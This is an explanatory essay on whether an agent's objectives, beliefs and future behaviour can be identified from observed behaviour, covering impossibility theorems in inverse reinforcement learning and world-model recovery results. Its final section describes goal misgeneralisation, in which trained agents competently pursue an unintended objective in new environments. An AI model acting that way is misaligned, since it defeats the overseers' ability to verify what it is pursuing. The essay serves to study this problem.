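Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, gives little reason to reject these degenerate pairs, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and show that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

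Suppose the simplest pair that fits a woman's behaviour needs a program of 1,000,000 bits. We can add a few lines that run the planner on the reward function to get her policy π, then output a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero. The extra lines are the same for every agent. If they take 200 bits, the indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. Similar lines produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Whatever the figures, each degenerate pair needs at most c more bits than the simplest pair, where c is a constant that depends on the programming language and not on the woman.

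For the negated pair, the extra lines only have to reverse the planner and the reward. Reversing them again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c.

The degenerate pairs are only "almost as simple", so Occam's razor could still count against them. A common rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so 10 extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the true pair happened to be the simplest, and each degenerate pair took 200 more bits to describe, an observer using this rule would dismiss the degenerate pairs. The theorem limits the size of the gap but allows this case. However, it gives no reason to expect the original pair to be simpler than its negative. In a language with a short command for "lowest" and a long one for "highest", the agent that gets everything wrong could be the simpler of the two.

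#### The part that is not a theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann also make the stronger conjecture that the "reasonable" pair, the one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, Occam's razor would favour the wrong pairs.

They give several informal arguments for this. A reasonable pair has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers changed how much the participants were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of that effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, while the indifferent pair doesn't treat anything as a bias. People also disagree about which pair is reasonable. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and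 people asked about the Allais paradox, a puzzle over gambles, have disagreed about which answer is rational. Thousands of years of thought about human rationality have also not produced a simple method for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

The argument from bias is weaker than it looks, because human behaviour is also very complex, and a reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the simplest one that fits. Perhaps the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by applying her planner to her objective. The reasonable pair would then be about as short as possible, and the degenerate pairs, which have to reproduce the same behaviour, could be slightly longer.

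*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) expresses the claim in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(R, p) > H(π). Someone who has learned the policy is indeed still uncertain about the pair behind it. But the inequality concerns uncertainty over many possible pairs and doesn't give the length of the shortest program for any particular pair.

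A reviewer of an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann also objected that they had assumed a key part of this complexity without justifying it, but found their later explanation convincing. The best evidence for the conjecture is probably that no one has found a simple method, though this does not prove it. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might favour the reasonable pair over the degenerate ones, but the negated pair's complexity would still be within c of the reasonable pair's.

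### Which rivals a test can expose

The negated pair matches the original in every environment. If the planner takes the environment M as a second input, and we define −p(R, M) as p(−R, M), then −p(−R, M) = p(R, M) for every M. So the three corridor tests cannot distinguish F from its negative. In Test B, for example, we changed the reward for entering the goal to −1, and F stayed away. The negated agent has a reward of +1 for entering the goal, but it also stays away because it takes the route with the lowest total reward.

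The two pairs differ only in what would count as help. The commuter, for example, takes the 20-minute bridge because she has never heard of the 17-minute back road. A friend should tell her about the back road if she wants a short drive, but send her round the 30-minute ring road if she wants a long drive and always chooses badly.

The same symmetry appears in measures of how strongly an agent pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by how much better one can predict its actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it acts at random. As in Skalse and Abate's work, a number β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. In one example, a mouse moves towards cheese 80 per cent of the time, and getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction has β = log 2, and the mouse scores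 0.19 on a scale where a perfect cheese-seeker scores 0.69. If we swap the signs, so that the cheese is worth −1, then β = −log 2 gives the same predictions and the same score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance by its supposed utility function. This would label the mouse a cheese-seeker, but only by a convention about the word "goal", since its behaviour fits both descriptions equally well.

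Agent T's fixed table is a different sort of rival, because adding a wall can reveal that it isn't searching. We could extend the table to cover more layouts. Five cells have four gaps between them, each either open or walled, so the table needs 16 layouts × 4 cells = 64 entries. A corridor of 21 cells would need about 21 million entries, while F's search program would hardly grow. A preference for simplicity is useful here because it favours the searching agent over a huge table that happens to agree with it.

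But an indifferent planner doesn't have to store a table. It can contain F's whole search program, including the goal to search for, and return the result even though its official objective is zero. No change to the corridor will distinguish that version from F. An observer therefore faces two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is not knowing what the agent will do in a new environment, which a suitable test can settle. The second is not knowing which of the agent's tendencies are aims and which are errors, and this can remain even if she can predict everything it will do.

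Physics has the second problem too. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could favour either theory, but for making predictions it doesn't matter which we use. With preferences, the choice can matter a great deal, because we may want to build a machine that satisfies them. In the discussion under the essay, a reader gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day. She may want the coffee, or she may wish she drank less but be unable to wake up without it. By the same reasoning, a machine could conclude that people who have never tried heroin want it and are making a mistake by abstaining.

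Behaviour can distinguish some rival explanations with opposite objectives, because their planners are not exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent Bob has been betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. We could separate these explanations by letting her see Bob's cards. If his hand is weaker, an Alice who wants money will call and an Alice who wants to lose will fold. But an Alice who wants to lose and always picks the worst action for doing so would call, just like the Alice who wants money.

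### The choice of programming language

The constant c depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. They therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform the operations that build the rival pairs, such as picking the largest value from a list. The draft's reviewer complained that the constant could still be large, which would weaken the result.

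This limits the theorem, but it doesn't help an observer much, because she would already need to know which pair is right to choose a language that makes it short.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. One could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the indifferent pair takes about as long to run as π itself. The greedy pair seems slower, because it has to run π once for each possible action to compare them, but they argue that a planner able to read the reward function's source code could recognise its form and run π only once. Requiring the planner and the objective to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow hybrids, such as an agent that is indifferent in half the states and greedy in the others.

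*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) treats a reward function as simple if it is sparse, meaning that it assigns rewards to only a few of the possible moves (1 per cent of them in one part of the work). R_π is not simple by this measure, because it gives a reward in every state. But a reward function that is zero everywhere is even sparser, and −R is as sparse as R. The method excludes the indifferent and negated planners by considering only policies that are optimal for their rewards, which is an assumption about the planner.

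### What else the observer may know

The theorem applies to an observer who knows only the policy, but most observers know more. An engineer who trained an agent with a reward for reaching the goal has some reason to think that the agent aims at the goal. This inference is consistent with the theorem, but it needs a premise that connects the training to the objective, because training that scores only behaviour would have given the negated pair the same score. The premise may also be false, as in cases of goal misgeneralisation.

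Even someone who knows an agent's complete program may not be able to tell what the agent wants. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent whose whole program is to keep pressing one of two buttons and to change buttons each time an outsider presses a switch. The agent may want to press the first button, with the switch forcing it to do something else. It may want to press the second, with the switch freeing it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what it wants. A reader objected that the example leaves out too much, and that if we knew the switch damaged the agent's chances of survival and reproduction, we would have grounds for calling its effect an injury. Such facts would help, but only if we assume that an agent's aims follow its evolutionary interests. Armstrong and Mindermann reject that assumption for humans, whose goals differ from their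 evolutionary interests. Knowing what the steps inside a program stand for can help too.

Knowing what an agent believes can also reduce the number of combinations that fit its behaviour. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) considers people who aim at a target and tend to fall short. They may be trying to avoid overshooting, or they may expect targets to be closer than they are. In one simulation, an overshoot was penalised about two and a half times as heavily as an equal undershoot. The method could not cleanly separate the effect of this penalty from that of a mistaken expectation about distance using the simulated responses. Both explanations are reasonable, and a coach would respond differently to each.

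*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that certain fixed biases can likewise be indistinguishable from a preference when an observer sees only a history of actions. It leaves open whether passive observation can identify a bias that changes with the person's beliefs.

Economists often deal with this ambiguity by fixing one of the unknowns. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a common assumption is "rational expectations", which means that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions. In other work, researchers assume that they know the reward, such as 1 if a tennis server wins the game and 0 if the server loses, and infer the beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the general point that behaviour can reveal an agent's model of the world if we already know its goal, but that we can't recover both at once without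 further assumptions.

Knowing how an agent learns can also help, if the assumption is strong enough. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines "no-regret" learners, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. A commuter could meet this condition by settling on the fastest road, without ever showing which of the slower roads she dislikes more. The results are better if the learner's choices are slightly random in the way Skalse and Abate assume. The paper then bounds the error in the inferred rewards based on how often the learner visits each state. But a perfect learner of this kind would have to know the exact value of every action, which people don't.

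### Why people agree about goals

If behaviour fits every objective equally well, something else must explain why people often agree about one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which objectives are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People could not have learned these beliefs from observation alone, because they would have needed some such beliefs to interpret what they observed.

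One of Gorman and Armstrong's examples is the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions, such as the rule that moral values matter more than taste, settle conflicts within one person. Programmers may build in assumptions like these without noticing when they label data or correct "obvious" errors. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand.

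This explanation does not contradict the theorem, because it adds a premise that the theorem lacks. Agreement also does not show that the shared assumptions are correct, since people who all misread someone in the same way would agree too.

There is more disagreement about how many assumptions would be enough. One reader of Armstrong's essay thought a few obvious ones would do. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He considered that enough to discard any reward function that favours stabbing, along with many others. Armstrong replied that any particular bad candidate is easy to exclude, but so many remain that excluding them all would amount to writing down the right answer by hand.

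The reader has a point about the extreme cases, since the single assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the negated pair. That assumption seems hard to object to as a general rule, but we still can't use it to determine whether the coffee drinker wants her coffee. It may also be false in particular situations, such as addiction, where a person might do worse by her own standards than if she acted at random.

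Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on the formal model the observer chooses. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Offering the mouse other food could separate some of these possibilities, but the observer must first decide which ones to include. Their conclusion is stronger than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which proves that behaviour can't settle the objective by itself but is compatible with there being a fact about what the agent wants.

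Researchers have to write their assumptions down. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) argues that escaping the impossibility result requires some assumption about good decision-making, but not perfect rationality. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models making decisions over several rounds with a partner. It estimates their preferences together with a short list of possible flaws: imprecise choices, a tendency to repeat earlier actions, planning only one step ahead, and occasional lapses. It favours combinations of preferences and flaws that make the model's observed actions likely, so it can attribute a repeated choice partly to habit and partly to preference. If a model has a systematic flaw that is not on the list, though, the method may mistake that flaw for a preference.

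## How far does observed behaviour limit what an agent will do elsewhere?

Without further assumptions, observed behaviour places no limit on what an agent will do elsewhere. If we take any rule that fits an agent's record and change what it prescribes in unobserved situations, the new rule fits the record just as well. If a commuter takes the same bridge every morning and never reaches 20 of the city's junctions, and she could turn left or right at each, then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies agree with everything anyone has seen her do. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, each of these policies is also compatible with any objective.

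Any prediction about what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation needs a premise that does not come from the agent's observed behaviour. The premise may concern the agent's planner, objective or beliefs, and some premises help much more than others.

### A perfect planner with unknown rewards

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what unlimited observation would reveal about an agent that is known to plan perfectly but whose rewards are unknown. The agent knows its environment and maximises its total discounted reward. When several actions tie for best, it takes each of them some of the time.

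In the earlier five-cell corridor, entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. This time the agent starts every run in cell 2. It goes right twice and finishes, so nobody sees it in cells 0 and 1. If those cells contain no rewards, it would go right from there too.

But the agent may also get 0.1 each time it pushes against the wall at the left end. Pushing for ever is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1 in cell 0, so going there is worth 0.9 from cell 1 and 0.81 from cell 2. The goal is worth 0.9 from cell 2, so the agent still goes right from there and its record is unchanged. But if we put it in cell 1, it will go left and push the wall for ever, because the goal is worth only 0.81 from that cell.

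Observed behaviour still limits the hidden reward. At 0.2 a push, going left from cell 2 would be worth 1.62, and the agent would abandon the goal, which contradicts the record. If moving from cell 2 to cell 1 carries a reward of −1, going left is worth only 0.62 and the agent stays on its usual path. Skalse and colleagues describe the general rule that rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained, but the rewards for leaving the visited region may have to compensate for whatever lies beyond it.

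Their exact condition uses a number Ψ(s) for each state s, which serves as the state's value under the new rewards. Writing R′(s, a, s′) for the new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the condition is

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

where E is the average over the states that may follow. The two sides must be equal for the best actions in s and for no others. In visited states, the best actions have to be the ones we saw the agent take, while in unvisited states they can be any actions at all. So we can pick whatever behaviour we like for the unvisited states, choose some values, and work backwards to rewards that make this behaviour optimal.

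Knowing the planner alone does not rule out any action in an unvisited state. We also need to know something about the rewards. For example, if we know that the corridor agent is rewarded only for entering one particular cell, we can infer from its two moves to the right that this is cell 4, and predict that it will also go right from cells 0 and 1.

The assumption about ties matters too. If an agent could never take some of its best actions, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, because every action would be equally good.

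Skalse and colleagues show that slightly random agents reveal more, because they sometimes try every action. In the corridor, such an agent would eventually enter cells 0 and 1, and we would see which way it prefers to go from there. With unlimited data, we learn its policy in every state it can reach. Its rewards are completely unconstrained only for moves it can never make. For other moves, we can still change the rewards in two ways without affecting its behaviour. One is to add potentials, as we did for agent G. The other can affect behaviour only if the environment changes.

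### When the same action leads somewhere else

Suppose the bridge gets the commuter to work on time on 90 per cent of days. Being on time is worth 10 to her and being late is worth 0, so the bridge is worth 9 on average. The ring road is always worth 5. She takes the bridge, but so would a driver with any other pair of rewards that averages 9 at these odds. Now roadworks reduce the chance of being on time to 80 per cent:

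| Reward for being on time | Reward for being late | Bridge at 90 per cent | Bridge at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 118 | −972 | 9 | −100 |
| −82 | 828 | 9 | 100 |

The driver in the second row switches to the ring road, and the other two stay on the bridge. The driver in the third row is happy to stay because she loves being late. Before the roadworks, nobody could have told the three apart by watching which road they took, even if they sometimes chose at random in the way just described.

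Skalse and colleagues prove a result about any change in the dynamics that alters the probabilities of an action's possible results. For any expected reward we choose, some reward function gives the action that expected reward under the new dynamics, yet was indistinguishable from the true reward function in training. The proof uses two equations, which require the rewards to have the old average under the old probabilities and the chosen average under the new ones. These equations always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ and each adds up to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other. The ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows the exact value the agent attached to every action in training.

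Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the dynamics change in even one state, two reward functions that fit the same training behaviour can rank policies in the new environment as differently as a reward function and its negative do. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, unless the agent's actions make no difference to what happens next.

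A tiny change can matter so much because the theorems allow rewards of any size. If the chance of being on time falls only from 90 to 89 per cent, a driver needs rewards of 1,099 for being on time and −9,801 for being late for the bridge to become worth −100. If we know that all her rewards lie between −20 and 20, that one-point fall can change the bridge's average worth by at most 0.4, so she will still prefer it to the ring road.

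The transfer theorem also depends on letting the reward refer to the next state. If the commuter's reward depends only on where she is and which way she turns, the bridge has a single reward of 9 whether or not she arrives on time, so there is nothing to redistribute between the two outcomes. But this assumes that she doesn't care about punctuality as such. The restriction also doesn't remove potentials, which were the problem in Fu and colleagues' maze.

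Skalse and Abate point out that a narrower set of possible rewards can avoid some of the negative results. For instance, if only one move in the environment carries a reward, no two candidate rewards differ by potential shaping, and their theorem about discounting no longer applies. Narrowing the set helps only if it still contains the true reward.

### A known objective with unknown beliefs

An observer may instead know what an agent is trying to achieve but not what it believes. A hospital that trains an AI system to improve one measure of health might be in this position. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines this case under generous assumptions. The agent maximises its expected utility, and the observer can see that utility in the data. The agent also has correct beliefs about the effects of every decision in the training environment, a condition the paper calls *grounding*.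 The observer has data on the results of every decision, including those the agent would not normally choose.

The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's outcome is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and blood pressure, which also affects the outcome, is either 1 or 0. Patients come in five equally likely kinds, and neither the AI nor the observer can see which kind a patient is. In training, treatment 0 works for two kinds and treatment 1 works for three, so the AI prefers treatment 1, which has a 0.6 probability of success compared with 0.4 for treatment 0.

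The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The AI's behaviour will depend on its world model, and the table shows two it could have. Each pair of outcomes lists the result of treatment 0 first, then treatment 1.

| Hidden kind | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training, both models | Outcomes with pressure at 1, model A | Outcomes with pressure at 1, model B |
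|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models match the training data exactly. With the second drug, an AI with model A expects 0.2 from treatment 0 and 0.8 from treatment 1, so it keeps giving treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 0.8 and 0.4, so it switches to treatment 0. The two AIs have the same objective and maximise it perfectly.

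#### How much the data still exclude

The observer does know something about the new patients. Kinds 1 and 4 had a blood pressure of 1 even without the second drug, so the drug changes nothing for them and any grounded model must give them the same outcomes as before. Treatment 1 works for both kinds and treatment 0 for only one, which contributes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the advantage of treatment 1.

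Nobody has seen patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5 with a blood pressure of 1, and these kinds make up 0.6 of the patients. In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI believes that treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, so the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. In the best case, it believes the reverse, and the advantage is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The worst case for treatment 0 is therefore an advantage of −0.8 over treatment 1.

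By the paper's two bounds, the AI may estimate that treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 by up to 0.4, or that treatment 0 is worse than treatment 1 by up to 0.8. Without data, both bounds would be 1. The observations narrow the range of possible beliefs about the difference, but the range still includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Model B is an example of the worst case for treatment 1.

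To rule out treatment 0, the observer needs the advantage of treatment 1 to stay positive even in its worst case. When the AI has no other information about the patient, the condition is

P₁(good outcome, pressure 1) − P₀(good outcome, pressure 1) > 1 − P₀(pressure 1),

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities in training under treatments 1 and 0. The left side is the advantage among patients who already resembled the new ones, and the right side is the share who did not. In the example, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. If 80 per cent of the training patients had had a blood pressure of 1, and the two probabilities on the left had been 0.7 and 0.3, the left side would have been 0.4 and the right side 0.2. The AI would then be certain to choose treatment 1. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the condition can never hold unless more than half the training patients had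 the new value.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that the condition is exact. Whenever it fails for every pair of decisions, two models can fit all the data and still rank the decisions in opposite ways. More data of the same kind will not show which model is right, because the example already uses the true probabilities.

Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the worst cases become about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI ignores small differences in utility, the guaranteed advantage has to exceed the smallest difference the AI reacts to.

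Assumptions about causes can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose we and the AI both knew that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. The training patients with a blood pressure of 1 would then be typical of everyone. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the AI would expect success rates of 1.0 and 0.5 with the second drug and would certainly choose treatment 1. The paper also gets tighter bounds from a weaker assumption, that there is no such hidden factor among patients who share some third characteristic.

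#### Several environments, or an unknown change

Data from other environments help because conditions there can be closer to the new ones. Suppose the new patients will all have a blood pressure of 1 and follow a special diet. If only 30 per cent of the training patients met both conditions, the AI's beliefs about the other 70 per cent are unconstrained. If the AI has also learned the effects of its treatments in a hospital where everyone follows the diet and 60 per cent of patients have a blood pressure of 1, its beliefs about only the other 40 per cent there are unconstrained. The observer can calculate the limits separately for each environment and use the tightest, so an extra environment in which the AI is grounded never makes the prediction worse.

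The second drug was a precise change. If the observer and the AI instead know only that something about blood pressure will be different, the data rule out nothing. The change might reverse the blood pressure of every patient in the table, giving kinds 1 and 4 a value of 0 and the others a value of 1. Every patient would then be in a condition that nobody has seen. The AI could believe that either treatment would always work and the other never would, so the worst case for each is −1.

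Partial information about the change helps somewhat. Suppose the AI moves to an older population where the share of patients with a blood pressure of 1 is 90 per cent instead of 40 per cent, and nobody knows why. For those patients, the worst cases are about −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. As the share rises to 100 per cent, the worst cases return to −0.4 and −0.8.

#### When the agent pursues a proxy

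So far we have assumed that the observer knows the AI's objective exactly. But an AI trained to improve a biomarker may have learned a different standard of health, one that usually agrees with the biomarker. Let α be the lowest probability, across all combinations of treatment and blood pressure in training, that a patient with a good biomarker is also healthy by the AI's standard.

In 0.4 of the patients, treatment 1 produced both a good biomarker and a blood pressure of 1. If α is 0.9, the AI must count at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of all patients as successes for treatment 1. It might believe that treatment 0 would succeed for everyone, so the worst case for treatment 1 is 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. If α is 0, the observer knows nothing about how the AI's standard relates to the biomarker, and the worst case for both treatments is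 −1.

Even with α at 1, the limit for treatment 1 would be −0.6 rather than −0.4, because the assumption covers only patients with good biomarkers, and the AI might also regard some patients with bad biomarkers as healthy. To recover the original limit, the observer would have to know that the two standards agree in both directions.

#### Beliefs about fairness

An agent can also have beliefs that affect none of its observable choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers whether an AI believes its decision is fair, meaning that a person would have done equally well if she had belonged to another group. If people in her position have an average utility of 0.7, the AI may believe that being in the other group would have changed this by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always includes zero, so an observer can never show from behaviour that the AI believes it is being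 unfair. The range is also always 1 wide, which is too wide for the observer to show that the AI believes it is close to being fair.

### What competence reveals about beliefs

The medical AI was hard to predict because we had seen it in only one environment. If we saw it choose well in many environments, we could work out much of what it believes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

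Their method is to mix changes together and find the point at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose we tell the medical AI that a fraction q of its patients take the second drug and the rest are like the training patients. It can't tell which are which, and it must choose one treatment for everyone. In training, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2. Under model B it has a disadvantage of 0.4 with the drug, so its overall advantage is

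0.2 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × q = 0.2 − 0.6q.

An AI with model B switches to treatment 0 when q passes one-third. We can calculate the previously unseen −0.4 from that switching point and the known advantage of 0.2. An AI with model A never switches in this test, so to measure its advantage we would have to mix in another change that favours treatment 0.

Richens and Everitt show that with enough such mixtures, an optimal agent's decisions determine the causal relations among all the variables that influence its utility, as well as their probabilities. This holds for almost all tasks in which the right decision depends on the environment and no decision alters it. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the model recovered from them has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients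 have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem is consistent with the bounds for the medical AI because it assumes much more. It requires the agent to perform well under changes to every relevant variable, whereas the observer in the hospital had data from a single environment. To use the theorem for prediction, an observer must also know that the agent will perform well after changes she has not tested, which is a large part of what she wanted to find out.

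#### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goal. The agent receives an instruction, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. The *depth* of the goal is the number of steps in the instruction. They prove that an agent competent at deep enough goals must have learned how its environment works, and that its choices alone are enough to recover this knowledge.

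Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with a probability we don't know. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or raise its right arm and have the door open on more than k. It must raise an arm before pushing, so its first movement shows which result it is more likely to achieve. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, a perfect robot raises its right arm for every k up to 69 and its left arm from 70 onwards. We can read the probability from the value of k at which it changes arms, before it pushes the door.

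Real agents sometimes fail. Let δ be the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so that with δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and n is the greatest depth at which the agent is this competent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With δ = 0.1 and goals of depth n = 101, we can recover a probability of 0.5 to within 0.075. Making the goals about four times as deep halves the possible error. But at the original depth, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent may be competent at all these goals without knowing whether the event is rare or impossible. That limits what we can predict in unusual situations, where rare events may matter most.

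This finding depends on the agent having goals that extend beyond its next action. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities, even if it achieves such goals perfectly.

They tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the formula predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one-half, and to agents that can't see the full state of their environment. It also shows that competence at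 a much smaller set of goals is enough.

The inference fails if the agent is not competent across the relevant goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that one can then construct a false model of the environment under which the same policy still appears competent. That model would fit everything the agent did but could still be wrong about what the agent's actions lead to.

Being able to pursue many goals in one environment also doesn't ensure that an agent can adapt when the environment changes. The two models of the medical AI give the same probability for every combination of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment, so an AI could learn all these probabilities perfectly and pursue any goal in the training hospital equally well with either model. Richens and colleagues argue more generally that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new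 goals in an old one.

#### The objective as a premise

Both results assume that the observer knows the objective, which is the utility function in Richens and Everitt and the agent's goal at each moment in Richens and colleagues. Richens and colleagues infer the environment from the policy and the goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the environment. An observer who is unsure of both the planner and the objective has only the policy to work from.

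An observer who is wrong about an agent's objective can therefore think it has an unusual belief. Suppose the robot knows that the door opens 70 per cent of the time but dislikes raising its right arm, and does so only when this gives it at least a 90 per cent chance of success. It will then change arms at k = 64. An observer who thinks it cares only about the stated goal will conclude that it believes the door opens about 64 per cent of the time. The observer can't tell from these questions alone whether the robot has that dislike or the mistaken belief.

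Even a correct world model does not determine how the agent will use it. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. If a robot has carried out every instruction in a long series of tests, we may be able to reconstruct its knowledge of the building in detail. To predict where it will go without instructions, we would also need to know its goal in that situation.

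## Do trained agents learn goals that only look right during training?

Some trained agents behave as if they had learned the wrong goal. Researchers have given agents a correct reward, watched them earn it reliably, and then seen them competently pursue something else in a new environment and score poorly on that reward. This is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from a loss of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders about, and from exploiting a flaw in a badly written reward, in which the agent still scores well on the reward it was given.

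### Objectives that training cannot separate

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem by calling a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose the goal in the five-cell corridor stays in cell 4 and a run stops when the agent reaches either end. Objective U gives 1 for entering the goal, and objective Ũ gives 1 for reaching the right-hand end. Going right is the only optimal policy for both.

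If the goal is now in cell 0 and the agent starts in cell 2, an agent with objective U goes left and collects 0.9. An agent with objective Ũ goes right as before, which earns 0.9 under Ũ and nothing under U. By the definition, an agent goal-misgeneralises if its policy is optimal for U in training but, under some new distribution, is optimal for another objective and does very badly on U. Friedl and colleagues don't set a threshold for "very badly".

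Their lemma starts from a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal for U in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and an objective Ũ that diverges badly from it under a new distribution, the method may produce an agent that goal-misgeneralises. They prove this with an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. The two objectives share their optimal policies in training, so this agent is also optimal for U there, and the method may produce it. Under the new distribution, it performs very badly according to U.

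The word "may" appears in both the lemma's assumption and its conclusion. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it may produce either. The lemma therefore turns the developers' uncertainty about the method into uncertainty about the agent, without giving probabilities. It would apply even to a method that produced the intended agent 999 times in 1,000, as long as the developers could not rule out the other agent. Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others, and the lemma does not show which.

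The definition is also very broad unless we restrict the alternative objectives. An agent that stops acting competently in a new environment would count as pursuing an objective that is zero everywhere, since any behaviour fits that objective.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, exclude such cases by comparing two explanations of an agent's trajectories. The first is that the agent pursues some objective from a list, and the second is that it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule. A policy goal-misgeneralises if it earns little reward and its trajectories are more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

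Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid where each candidate objective was to reach one particular square. For a policy that kept going to the goal's old location, the method gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that the policy was pursuing one of these objectives. The probability was 7 per cent for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. The method works if the list of objectives and their starting probabilities are sensible, but they admit that a useful list is hard to write for anything much larger than a grid.

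### Reporting the truth or matching the evaluator

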